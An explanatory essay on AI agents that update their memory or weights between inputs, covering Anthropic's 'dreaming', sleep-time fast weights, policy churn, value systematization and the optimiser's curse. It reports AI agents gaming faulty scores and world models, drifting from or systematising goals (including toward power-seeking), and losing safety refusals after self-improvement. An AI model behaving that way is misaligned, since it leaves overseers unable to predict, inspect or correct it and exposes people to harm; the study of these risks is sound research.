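A simpler technique, compaction, also shortens what an agent has to read. The model summarises the earlier part of a long conversation so that it can continue. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), compaction works within a single conversation, while dreaming draws on many sessions and several agents.

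Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says developers can let dreaming update the memory automatically or review the changes first. Dreaming writes a new memory and leaves the original intact, so a developer can go back to it. At launch, dreaming was a research preview, and Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* reported that developers could get it only through an access programme.

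An agent that dreams about its own sessions meets all three tests for a between-input update if the updates are automatic. If a developer reads the proposed notes and rejects some, that decision is new information from outside, and the change is closer to retraining by a developer. Pooling several agents' sessions is internal only if the whole group counts as the agent, as with the robots that swap logs at midnight.

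### A wrong note about a mountain

The clearest example of dreaming in Anthropic's article comes from the video game Pokémon Red. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian report on the article, describes it in most detail. Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures, stands near the entrance. Claude used the building as a landmark but wrote in its notes that it was in the east.

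Whenever Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain. It fell three times from the same one-way ledge, which sends the player back towards the road they came from. After the third fall, it walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City, on the far side of the mountain.

Anthropic's researchers then ran dreaming on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the new note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

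Claude received no new information about the game between the two runs. The log already contained enough to place the building correctly, but that information was missing from the note or garbled in it. If the system had kept only the notes, Claude would have had no basis for the correction. Dreaming also can't repair a note that went out of date after the last session, because the logs don't cover the change.

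Anthropic described one run with the wrong note and one with the corrected note. The two runs show that a single line of text can repeatedly send an agent the wrong way, and that rereading the log can be enough to fix the mistake. They can't show how much a correction helps on average, because a language model's play varies from run to run.

### Memory scores and what they compare

In another Pokémon experiment, two models each played for about 10,000 steps with a folder for notes. Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, created 413 files with nearly a million characters and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5, from June 2026, kept ten files with about 43,000 characters and won four badges. Sonnet's notes soon went out of date, and at one point it spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable mostly recorded strategies and rules it had worked out,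 which it couldn't read off the screen.

Fable 5 is a far more capable model and would probably play better with any notes, or none, so the comparison doesn't show that taking fewer notes wins more badges. Thomas points out that each model played one game, so this isn't a statistical comparison. It also concerns only the notes that models take while playing and doesn't involve dreaming.

The same caution applies to the scores on CL-Bench, a test of continual learning in which models answer questions about a database and can learn from their mistakes. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* gives average scores with and without memory. According to 杨, the older Sonnet 4.6 mostly filled its notes with unverified guesses on this benchmark. Opus 5 was the first model to test its rules before saving them. The table lists these scores alongside Anthropic's experiments with wikis.

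| Test | What Anthropic compared | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions, Opus 5.5 | No memory, then memory | 0.655 → 0.838 |
| Database questions, Sonnet 5.5 | No memory, then memory | 0.644 → 0.833 |
| 25 questions on a company's documents | A wiki after 2 dreaming sessions, then after 128 | 13% → 48% |
| The same 25 questions | Search alone, then search with the wiki | 53% → 61% |
| Questions that link several merger documents | Search alone, then the wiki | 73% → 87% |

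The database scores show that memory is useful, but most of that benefit could come from notes the models took as they worked. The comparison between 2 and 128 sessions is the best evidence that more dreaming produces a better memory. According to Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026), the material was about 350,000 internal documents, or some 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Claude had all the documents before it began dreaming, so the gain came from processing them.

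Even so, after 128 sessions the wiki alone scored 48%, slightly less than a plain search of the original documents. This is unsurprising because, by the data processing inequality, a wiki can't contain more information about the company than the documents it summarises, and it leaves out most of their text. It helps by bringing together facts that a search would return separately. This fits the merger results, where the questions required several sources. It also fits a task described in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), where searching for a single document was usually enough and the wiki brought no clear benefit.

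Adding the wiki to the search raised the score by eight points, or seven by IT之家's figures. On 25 questions, eight points equals two more complete answers, so a different set of questions could easily have given a different result. Building and maintaining the wiki also took computation that searching alone doesn't need.

In its launch post, Anthropic also reported that completion rates rose about sixfold when Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, tested agents with dreaming. The post doesn't give the rate before or after, but a sixfold rise means the agents had been completing at most about 17% of their tasks. The agents' new notes included ways around problems with file types. If a few such problems had been blocking most of the tasks, a handful of notes could account for the whole rise. The improvement would then be real, but we could infer little from it about how dreaming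 affects tasks that agents can already do.

All of these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own product or from a customer it chose to quote. They may still be accurate, and Anthropic published unflattering details, such as the harm from unverified guesses and stale notes. But it chose the tasks and which runs to describe, so outsiders would need to repeat the experiments on their own tasks to confirm the results. Lin and colleagues also had a commercial interest in their result, since Letta sells memory software, but they released their code and data so that others could check it.

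Memory may not always help. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which some facts changed over time. After the change, an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. Dreaming is partly meant to remove stale notes, but the study doesn't show whether it would have closed the gap. Comparing products is even harder because, according to Mozilla's *Building a Model Card for Sovereign, Measurable AI Memory*, developers scatter the relevant information across documentation and marketing material, when they publish it at all. Mozilla and the research institute Mila have proposed a standard document in which developers would describe what their memory system does and give evidence that it works.

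### Turning recent context into weights

A model can also store the results of idle-time processing in its weights. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, built a model that does this whenever its context window is full. The model goes over the text several times, changes some of its weights, and then clears the window.

The method addresses a cost of ordinary language models, which keep an entry for every token in the window and look back over all of them. When the text doubles in length, the stored entries double and the total work of looking back quadruples. Many recent models therefore add layers with a memory of fixed size, a grid of numbers S that researchers call fast weights. The model changes this grid as it reads, while its ordinary weights stay as training left them. In simplified form, the rule for each token is:

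new S = α · old S + β · v kᵀ

Here k is a key, v is the value to store under it, α sets how much of the old memory to keep, and β sets how strongly to write the new entry. The model looks up a value by multiplying the memory S by a query q. For example, the bay could have the key (1, 0) and the dock the key (0, 1), with their distances from the depot, 3 and 7 minutes, as the values. If the memory starts empty and α and β are both 1, storing both entries makes S equal to (3, 7), and the query (0, 1) returns 7. Real models use a much larger S and store many more entries, which partly overwrite one another, so some detail is lost.

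In an ordinary model of this kind, each stretch of text passes through the layers once before the window clears. Lee and colleagues have the model make N passes instead, updating the fast weights each time. During this phase, which they call sleep, the model receives no new tokens. Afterwards it answers each question in a single pass. In training, they adjusted the ordinary weights so that the model would answer correctly using the memory left after sleep.

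One of their tests shows why a single pass may not be enough. The model read four 24-digit binary strings, and the researchers cleared its context window after each one. It then had to give the first digit each string would have after t steps of Rule 110, a cellular automaton like those in the experiments on epiplexity. A model without fast weights can only guess, since it no longer has the strings. A model with fast weights but no extra passes did well when t was small, but got worse quickly as t grew.

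The amount to remember was the same throughout, so a lack of storage can't explain the decline. The model had too little computation to work out the later steps before it lost the text. Extra passes during sleep improved the results, especially on problems that needed the most reasoning steps. Lee and colleagues found similar gains on a task that involves following links through a network and on mathematics word problems. They trained all the models on limited data, so the failures don't prove that a model without sleep could never learn these tasks.

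This sleep takes place between inputs and uses no outside information. The change it makes survives the clearing of the context window, as intended. In the experiments, however, the fast weights started from zero for every new sequence, so the change lasted only about as long as a conversation. If a developer carried the fast weights over from one day to the next, the change to the agent's policy would last longer.

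Lee and colleagues mention a related method by Behrouz and colleagues, which consolidates a language model's memories using reinforcement learning, additional parameters, distillation from a teacher model into a student, and synthetic data. If a deployed model kept the additional parameters, the change could outlast any one conversation. It would count as coming from the agent alone if the teacher were an earlier copy of the same model, but not if the teacher were a separate model.

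Weight-based memory also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone who opened Claude's notes could have read the mistaken claim that the Pokémon Center was east of Mt. Moon and checked it against a map. If Claude had stored the same mistake in fast weights, a person inspecting them would have seen only numbers, and would probably have had to ask Claude about the mountain to discover the mistake.

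## Why sound reasoning can still produce unforeseen behaviour

Claude kept losing its way at Mt. Moon because of a false note, and it is natural to put surprising behaviour down to mistakes of this kind. But suppose an agent's world model predicts correctly and its judge correctly measures whatever it scores. People who watch the agent may still see it do things they thought unlikely. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

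1. The agent's new policy depends on a computation that the observers have not done.
2. The observers often have no cheaper way to get the result.
3. The new policy can differ from the old one in situations where nobody has watched the agent.
4. No outside event marks the change.

An agent's new policy can surprise observers if four premises hold. The observers have not done the computation that produced the policy, and they have no shortcut for predicting it. The policy differs from the old one in unfamiliar situations, so they may not notice the difference soon. No event marks the change, so they do not know when to test again. Each premise has exceptions, and these determine how much surprise to expect.

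### Repeating the agent's computation

An engineer who has the warehouse robot's software, logs and random numbers can run the night's update on another computer and get exactly the same new policy, but this takes as much computing as the update itself. If 1,000 robots each spend eight hours a night updating, repeating their updates takes 8,000 machine-hours a night and produces up to 1,000 different policies, which somebody still has to examine. A manufacturer that can't see its customers' logs can't repeat the updates.

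The best-known argument that shortcuts are often unavailable goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He never wrote a story he had in mind about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, applies the idea to programs, arguing that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. If a weak chess player always knew where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, would move next, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself, so she wouldn't be a weak player.

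A reader objects in a comment below the article that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper, only far more slowly. That is true, and it shows that the principle is really about how much computation prediction takes. The weak player could also predict every move by running a second copy of Deep Blue, but she would then have to repeat the whole computation. A method that predicted every move with a fraction of the computation would amount to a more efficient Deep Blue, which may exist but would have to be found.

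In some domains, shortcuts are easy to find. Arbital makes an exception for domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play, as in noughts and crosses. The robot's trip to the dock is nearly as simple. An engineer with the same logs can quickly find the seven-minute route, and she doesn't need to know how the robot searches, because any correct method that runs to completion finds the shortest route.

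An agent's behaviour is harder to predict when it stops before finding the best answer, as chess programs usually must. When the robot replayed its two legs with a small learning rate, it kept to its old route for three passes and switched routes on the fourth. To predict which route it would take, an engineer who knew the best one would also have needed to know how many passes the robot could complete overnight.

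Checking a result can also take much less work than predicting it. Finding the factors of 8051 takes some effort, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. If the robot displayed its new route before driving it, the engineer could quickly check it by adding up the two legs. The lack of a shortcut for predicting the result therefore matters most when the agent acts before anyone checks its conclusion.

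### Predicting the result without the moves

Observers who can't predict an agent's moves may still be able to predict the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as a program gets stronger, we become less sure what it will do next and surer of the outcome. An opponent who has an even chance of guessing each of Deep Blue's moves has about one chance in a trillion of guessing 40 in a row, but she can still be almost certain that it will beat her.

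Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you gave a 2% chance, you suspect it has found something you missed, and you expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you expect to win sooner.

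One could object that the surprise is harmless when the reasoning is sound. A warehouse manager wants goods to reach the dock quickly. If the robot's world model and judge are correct, she can expect its updates to shorten the trip, and she doesn't need to know which aisle it will take.

The objection holds only for what the agent is optimising. Someone who knows that Deep Blue will win still doesn't know how many pieces will be left on the board or how long the game will last. Suppose the robot can get through the bay in 7.0 minutes along the wall or in 6.9 minutes through the middle of the packing area. A judge that scores only minutes, and scores them correctly, will choose the route through the packing area to save six seconds. At 40 trips a day, the robot saves four minutes, and the packers, who were never interrupted before, are interrupted 40 times. The manager correctly forecast a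 shorter trip, but the robot's behaviour still surprises the packers.

The objection would succeed if the judge scored everything the observers cared about. A designer can add a penalty for interrupting people, but only if she has thought of it. This hardly matters in chess, because the players have agreed that only the result counts, but in a building full of people, many things matter that nobody has included in the score.

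Observers can also predict some of the means an agent will use. Arbital describes someone who finds an alien machine with superconducting cables. She could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the machine is for, because efficient power transmission is useful for many purposes. An engineer can similarly expect the robot to keep its battery charged, whatever else it works out overnight. Such predictions cover only broad strategies, though, and wouldn't have warned the packers about the robot's specific behaviour.

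### How a small update can change many actions

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can change its behaviour abruptly. Suppose a robot gives waiting at a crossing a value of 1.00 and driving on a value of 0.99. If an update lowers the value of waiting to 0.98, the robot will drive on. The choice reverses whenever an update changes which action has the higher value, so a small update is enough when the values are close. A policy that chooses at random, with slightly higher odds for the better action, would hardly change. Under the usual formula for such policies, the chance of waiting would fall from 50.25% to 49.75%.

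An update to a table of values changes only the entries it works on. A neural network computes all its values from the same weights, so training on one situation can change the agent's choice in another. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), measured how often this happens. They trained two kinds of agent on 15 Atari video games and compared each agent's network before and after a single update, using situations from the agent's own record. On average, the preferred action changed in about 9% of situations for one kind of agent and 6% for the other.

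Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take for an agent's preferred action to change in 10% of situations. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured figure was about one. At that rate, an agent that makes ten million updates during training changes its preferred action in each situation about a million times.

Most of this churn does not improve the policy. In the game Pong, about 5% of preferred actions still changed with each update after the agent's score had levelled off. The score can stay level despite such changes because many choices do not affect it. For example, moving left while the character is falling may have no effect, and going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up.

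Schaul and colleagues attribute the churn to noisy updates in a network where every update can change the output for every situation. Churn dropped sharply when they froze all but the last layer of the network, and it also dropped with a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest. But it stayed high when the network kept training on data from a single fixed policy, the test most similar to replaying old logs overnight.

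These measurements date from 2022 and concern small networks that play games. They cover only situations the agents had already met, so they show that changes spread beyond the examples in an update, but not how far they reach into new situations. Churn may be specific to certain kinds of training, since preliminary tests with a network that recognises handwritten digits found much less of it.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) extends the analysis by describing how unintended changes in the estimated values cause unintended changes in the policy during training, and vice versa. It also explores ways to reduce them. For language models, the closest evidence is Wilson and colleagues' experiment with majority votes, which shows how widely updates spread but not how often they reverse the model's preferred answer.

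Policy changes that don't affect an agent's score can still surprise people. If a robot switches between two seven-minute routes, a worker who has learned where it usually drives may step into its path.

### Changes that nobody sees happen

An update between inputs gives observers no reminder to test the agent again, unlike a software release, which has a version number, or a correction, which somebody remembers giving. The update still leaves traces inside the system, such as a changed file or a processor that ran all night. An operator who logs every change to the weights and notes will know when the policy changed, but not what the agent will now do differently. Updates are therefore most likely to go unnoticed where nobody keeps such a log.

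*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) ranks the parts of an agent by how easily people can observe changes in them. Changes to a file that describes the agent's character are easiest to observe, because a reviewer can compare two versions line by line. Changes to memory are harder, because people can read an entry without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions, and changes to weights are hardest. The ranking rests on Tallam's judgement rather than measurement, but it fits the difference between Claude's readable note about the mountain and the same mistake hidden in fast weights.

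Tallam also ran a small experiment on whether restoring the visible part of an agent restores its behaviour. The agent, a GPT-4.1 mini model, began with a self-description that emphasised caution. Tallam changed the description to favour quick, decisive answers and let the agent save memories while simulated users rewarded speed and confidence. Another model then scored its answers to five tasks for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 for the original agent and 7.0 for the changed one. When Tallam restored the cautious description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the shift remained:

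(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

A reviewer who read only the self-description would have thought the original agent was back. However, the experiment doesn't show that the edited description caused the remaining shift. The users had asked for speed, and the agent may have remembered what they wanted. To separate the two explanations, Tallam would have needed an agent that kept the cautious description throughout and interacted with the same users. The memories also came from new interactions, so the experiment tested hidden change in general, not updates made between inputs.

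### When reflection changes the goal

Because Deep Blue's programmers had fixed its goal, observers could predict that it would win. If an agent can revise its goals between inputs, observers may not be able to predict even the result.

In *Value systematization*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo describes one way sound reasoning might produce unforeseen behaviour. An agent systematises its values when it learns to treat them as special cases of simpler, broader values. Physicists did the same with beliefs when they recast Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and overrides some others. Ngo says the agent has to balance simplicity against keeping its existing values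 and goals, which he calls conservatism.

Suppose the robot runs on a language model and its notes contain three rules: give way to staff, stay out of the packing area at lunchtime, and don't sound the horn near the office. Overnight, it replaces them with a single rule, "avoid disturbing people". It behaves as before in every situation its makers tested. But if a worker on the warehouse floor steps backwards into its path, the new rule may stop it from sounding its horn, which the old rules allowed.

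Even with perfect reasoning, the robot could have reached a different result. "Do what the staff would want" also covers all three rules, and a robot following it would sound the horn. An engineer can check an estimate of a route's length against the true length, but the three old rules don't determine which summary is correct. Repeating the computation with different random numbers might produce the other rule.

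Ngo's examples for advanced AI have higher stakes. A system that values curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources might systematise these values into a goal of gaining power over the world. One that values obedience and human morality might come to aim at what humans would have wanted under ideal conditions. He thinks such changes are hard to predict or detect, though some would be good. He also describes an opposite process, in which a broad value narrows. An AI that values acquiring resources might come to value only money if money is the only resource it encounters in training. Ngo admits that his account is vague, and he does not estimate how likely either process is.

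Some alignment researchers now apply Ngo's idea to language agents that keep learning after release. They point out that reflection matters much more when an agent saves its conclusions. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a certain conclusion in any one session, and its copies run 1,000 sessions a day. Without memory, the conclusion would affect about one session every ten days. If the copies share a memory that keeps the conclusion, it could affect every session after the first one to reach it.

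Reflection can also lead an agent to consider unfamiliar situations without any new input. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Seth Herd notes that people often test a decision by imagining it repeated. For example, someone asked for five dollars might consider what to do if asked a hundred more times. An AI might ask how its goals would apply if it ran the world. Its training would not have covered this case, so its answer could be far from what its developers intended. If it saved the answer as a general rule, the rule could affect its ordinary work.

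### Whether agents must question their ends

An agent can rethink how it pursues its goals without changing the goals themselves. AlphaZero reworked its whole style of play, but it could not decide that checkmate was unimportant. Similarly, a robot whose judge is a fixed program that counts minutes cannot change what the program counts. An agent that can change its goals has a reason not to, because it would expect its future self to do less for its current goals. It also doesn't need to resolve every conflict between its values. People often act on whichever value feels stronger at the time without working out a general principle.

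The researchers who expect reflection on goals reply that means and ends are hard to separate. An agent that plans a long project has to ask whether each intermediate goal is still worth pursuing, so it already questions goals. They admit that it is less clear whether this questioning would spread to its highest goals. Language agents also have to interpret vague instructions. If a manager tells the robot to be quick and considerate without saying how to balance the two, it has to decide how many seconds of delay to accept to avoid interrupting someone before it can plan a route.

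The opposing view is convincing for agents whose goal is stored in a separate program that the update cannot change. It is less convincing for language agents, whose goals are stored in the same weights and notes as everything else they know. Experiments are needed to find out whether these agents revise their goals when they reflect on how to achieve them.

*Incoherent Values?*, a summary of tests of models' preferences, reports that the values of current language models are not yet fully coherent. These models may therefore have inconsistencies to revise when they reflect. For example, an incoherent agent might prefer A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+. If A+ is just A with something extra, the sensible repair is to give up one of the two preferences that involve B. Either choice makes the agent consistent, but B ends up ranked first if the agent gives up preferring A to B, and last if it gives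 up preferring B to A+.

### Experiments on self-revision

The closest experiment so far is in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026). Six language models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. They started from an empty prompt, tested drafts in conversations with copies of themselves, and decided when to stop. Stroganov let them do whatever they liked in some runs and told them to make themselves happier or better in others. Each model did three runs under each of the three instructions, 54 in all. A saved rewrite is much like a between-input update, because the models received no outside evaluation of their drafts.

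No model adopted a value that favoured deception, manipulation or harm. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs for every model, usually from the first version. But in 22 of the 54 runs, a later version dropped words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier one had included. Of the 18 final prompts that models wrote to make themselves happier, eight no longer described a user.

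One run looks somewhat like value systematization. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its 269-word prompt to eight words by the sixth version: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It had concluded that the values alone produced the behaviour, so instructions for carrying them out were unnecessary. In its own tests, it found no loss compared with the previous, 50-word version. But those tests could only cover situations the model thought to try, and the robot's "avoid disturbing people" has the same weakness.

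Changes in a prompt are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. GPT-4o rewrote its prompt 101 times in one run and often described the result as a major advance. Stroganov took 20 of these changes and, for each, generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new. A judge that did not know which prompt had produced which answer had no consistent preference in any of the 20 cases. So an agent can keep revising its description of itself with little visible effect, and an agent whose stated values stay the same may still change its behaviour. Stroganov told the models to rewrite themselves and their weights stayed fixed, so the runs provide little evidence about whether an agent would revise its goals unprompted.

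*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents different sets of values and let some of them revise those values at each round. Revision narrowed the range of the agents' average scores to a third of what it was with fixed values. These scores measure how well the agents solved programming problems, so they can't show whether the agents' goals had changed in other ways.

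In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents in a simulated stock-trading task pursued profit for 15 steps and then received a new goal, to minimise emissions. Some model families adopted the new goal much better than others, and more explicit instructions helped some of them. The old goal persisted because the agents could still see the earlier messages, so the experiment doesn't test whether reflection produces new goals.

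*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) warns that when agents summarise their own reflections, the loss of nuance can gradually shift their objectives without any malicious input. That shift would result from a faulty summary, whereas Ngo's process could occur without one.

Tim Hua argues in *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* that researchers can start studying these processes now. No published experiment seems to have shown an agent's goals changing through reflection alone and then changing its behaviour. A direct test would give many copies of an agent the same values and record, cut off all input, and let them reflect. Half would keep their conclusions and half would lose them. Researchers would then put all the copies in situations where the original values and their likely simplifications call for different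 actions, such as when a worker steps backwards into the robot's path.

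## When the world model or the judge is wrong

An agent that improves its policy without new observations tends to choose plans that look good because of errors in its world model or judge. For example, suppose the warehouse robot compares 20 routes to a new dock. Each route actually takes 10 minutes, but the robot has only estimates pieced together from old logs. The errors in these estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes.

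A single estimate is more than two minutes too low only 16% of the time. Among 20 estimates, though, there is a 97% chance that at least one is that far off, and the robot picks the lowest. On average, the lowest of 20 such errors is 1.87 standard deviations below zero, so the chosen route appears to take:

10 − 1.87 × 2 ≈ 6.3 minutes

When the robot drives it, the trip still takes 10. The gap widens as the robot considers more routes:

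| Routes compared | Apparent time of the best-looking route | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 7.7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 6.3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 5.0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.5 minutes | 10 minutes |

Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. A longer night of searching makes the robot's forecast worse without making the trip any shorter.

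Choosing the route that looks fastest still makes sense when the routes' true times differ. If the true times also varied around 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the route that looked fastest out of 20 would, on average, appear to take 4.7 minutes but actually take 7.4, so the robot would save about half as much time as it expected.

A robot that knows how large its errors usually are can allow for the curse without new data. It would notice that its 20 estimates vary no more than errors alone would explain, and would expect about 10 minutes from every route. But it has to drive a particular route to find out how long that route takes. A robot that doesn't correct its estimates will switch to whichever route looks shortest after its first trip takes 10 minutes. About half of its estimates are below 10 minutes, so it may try ten different routes in ten days without finding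 a faster one.

### Model exploitation

Model exploitation happens when a policy does well in a world model because of the model's errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it by comparing two policies, π and π′. The model is exploitable if some pair satisfies:

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

J is a policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. One policy has the higher J in the real environment, but the other has the higher J in the model. The faulty clock caused this kind of disagreement by making a 12-minute route look like a seven-minute one.

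The paper proves that these reversals are almost unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large set of policies. If the set includes every policy that can change its behaviour over time, a model is safe from exploitation only if it ranks all policies in their true order or rates them all the same. Limiting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. But the proof shows only that a reversed pair exists. The two policies might differ by one second, or the agent's search might never find them.

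In a 2018 paper, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a game based on *Doom*, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The agent found a way of moving that could keep the model's monsters from firing at all. It survived almost to the time limit in the model, but did no better in the real game than an agent acting at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, the trick became unreliable, and the agent learned policies that worked better in the real game.

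A year later, Michael Janner and colleagues limited how far ahead an agent could imagine. As *Physical AI* (2026) explains, their method starts short imagined sequences from situations that really occurred, so the agent relies less on distant predictions. The survey also recommends treating uncertain predictions cautiously, collecting new real-world data and testing the policy in the physical world. An agent can shorten its imagined sequences and treat uncertain predictions cautiously overnight, but collecting data and physical testing require new observations.

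Another survey, *World Models* (2026), still calls model exploitation a central concern. One reason is that an agent's record mostly covers the situations its old policy led to. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that a changed policy leads to. The survey describes a robot-training method that addresses this by feeding the updated policy's behaviour back into the model. The warehouse robot can't do this overnight because it hasn't driven the new route yet.

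Some policies don't exploit their world models much. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual rewards differed little over 30 test episodes in which the agent had to swing a jointed pendulum upright. The paper suggests this is probably because the agent planned only a short way ahead, and that replanning at every step may also have helped. But the agent used a new observation of the pendulum's position each time it replanned.

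### How the loss grows with the planning horizon

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced, limits how much harm an inaccurate world model can do. Suppose the agent earns between 0 and 1 point per step, and the model gets the points right but puts up to a share ε of the probability on the wrong next situation. H is the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. An agent with a discount of 0.99 therefore plans about 100 steps ahead and can earn at most 100 points. For any policy, the lemma states:

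error in the policy's value ≤ ε × H × (H − 1)

The bound grows with roughly the square of the horizon (*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). This is because the model can go wrong at any step, and each mistake can affect all the steps after it.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this counts some mistakes more than once. If a prediction has already gone completely wrong, it can't go wrong again. They replaced the bound with the smallest one that always holds:

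error in the policy's value ≤ H × ε(H − 1) / (1 + ε(H − 1))

With a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the two bounds are:

| Horizon, and maximum total reward | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | As a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 91% |

At a horizon of 1,000, the original bound is useless because it allows an error ten times larger than the most reward the agent could earn.

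As with the robot's misjudged route times, an agent that optimises inside the model can choose a policy that falls short of the best one by up to twice the error in the table. At a horizon of 10, this shortfall can be up to 17% of the maximum reward. At a horizon of 100, the bound is almost the entire maximum reward. To guarantee a shortfall of no more than 10% with this model, the agent could plan only about six steps ahead.

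These figures describe the worst case. In Lobel and Parr's example, the misplaced 1% leads to a situation where the agent gets no reward and can never leave, as when a robot falls down a stairwell. Most prediction errors in a warehouse delay the robot by a few seconds, and it can recover from them.

However, it can be hard to tell how accurate the model is in the situations the new policy will lead to. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma, in which the error also depends on how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. A model could predict last month's trips almost perfectly and still be wrong about the passage that the policy favours after tonight's update.

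### Language agents that became less safe

A faulty judge can mislead an agent in much the same way. Reward hacking means doing well by a faulty score while doing worse at what the designers wanted. One example is the collapse of models rewarded for agreeing with themselves. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking by keeping the real environment and changing the score. With language agents, the judge may also score the task correctly but not score safety.

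*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language agents became less safe as they improved at their tasks. It examined changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps in which the agent uses its language model).

Some of these agents gathered new data by acting in an environment, which Yang and colleagues distinguish from generating data with the model's own parameters. The table gives Shao and colleagues' main before-and-after results, with higher percentages meaning safer behaviour:

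| What changed | Safety measure | Before | After | After a remedy | Did new data enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, Absolute Zero, 7-billion-parameter base model | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | No |
| Weights, Absolute Zero, 7-billion coding model | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% | Not reported | No |
| Weights, Absolute Zero, 14-billion coding model | Refusals to write malicious code | 32.5% | 5.0% | Not reported | No |
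| Memory, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | Yes, from work on 50 software problems |
| Workflow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | No, beyond a fixed set of practice problems |

The Absolute Zero models are the closest match to an agent improving between inputs, because they trained on exercises they set themselves. All four models tested became less safe on all three general safety tests. On one test, the 7-billion-parameter base model's score fell by 4.5 points, which is only 18 of 400 requests and could be chance. But on another test, which had more than 21,000 requests, scores fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

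Some of this decline may reflect greater ability. A model that tries to fulfil a harmful request but fails can count as safe, so a more capable model may score worse without being more willing to help. This explanation is less convincing for the coding models, whose results are counts of refusals. The smaller model refused 50 of 160 requests for malicious code before training and 1 afterwards.

Shao and colleagues also tested an agent that had learned to use a computer by practising on real software, so this agent did receive new data. The share of unsafe tasks it completed rose from 39.5% before training to 55.3% afterwards. For example, it had refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers on social media, but it carried out the request after training.

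The coding agent in the memory experiment kept its weights fixed. It worked on software problems for three rounds and summarised what had succeeded. With these notes, it solved 60% of the problems instead of 46%, but refused far fewer requests for malicious code. The prompt also had a new instruction to learn from the notes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the notes themselves. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined cases in which retrieved experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. It found that even harmless experience can override safety constraints, because it consists largely of instructions for getting things done. For example, a note about how to light something may be harmless in one setting but dangerous in a home.

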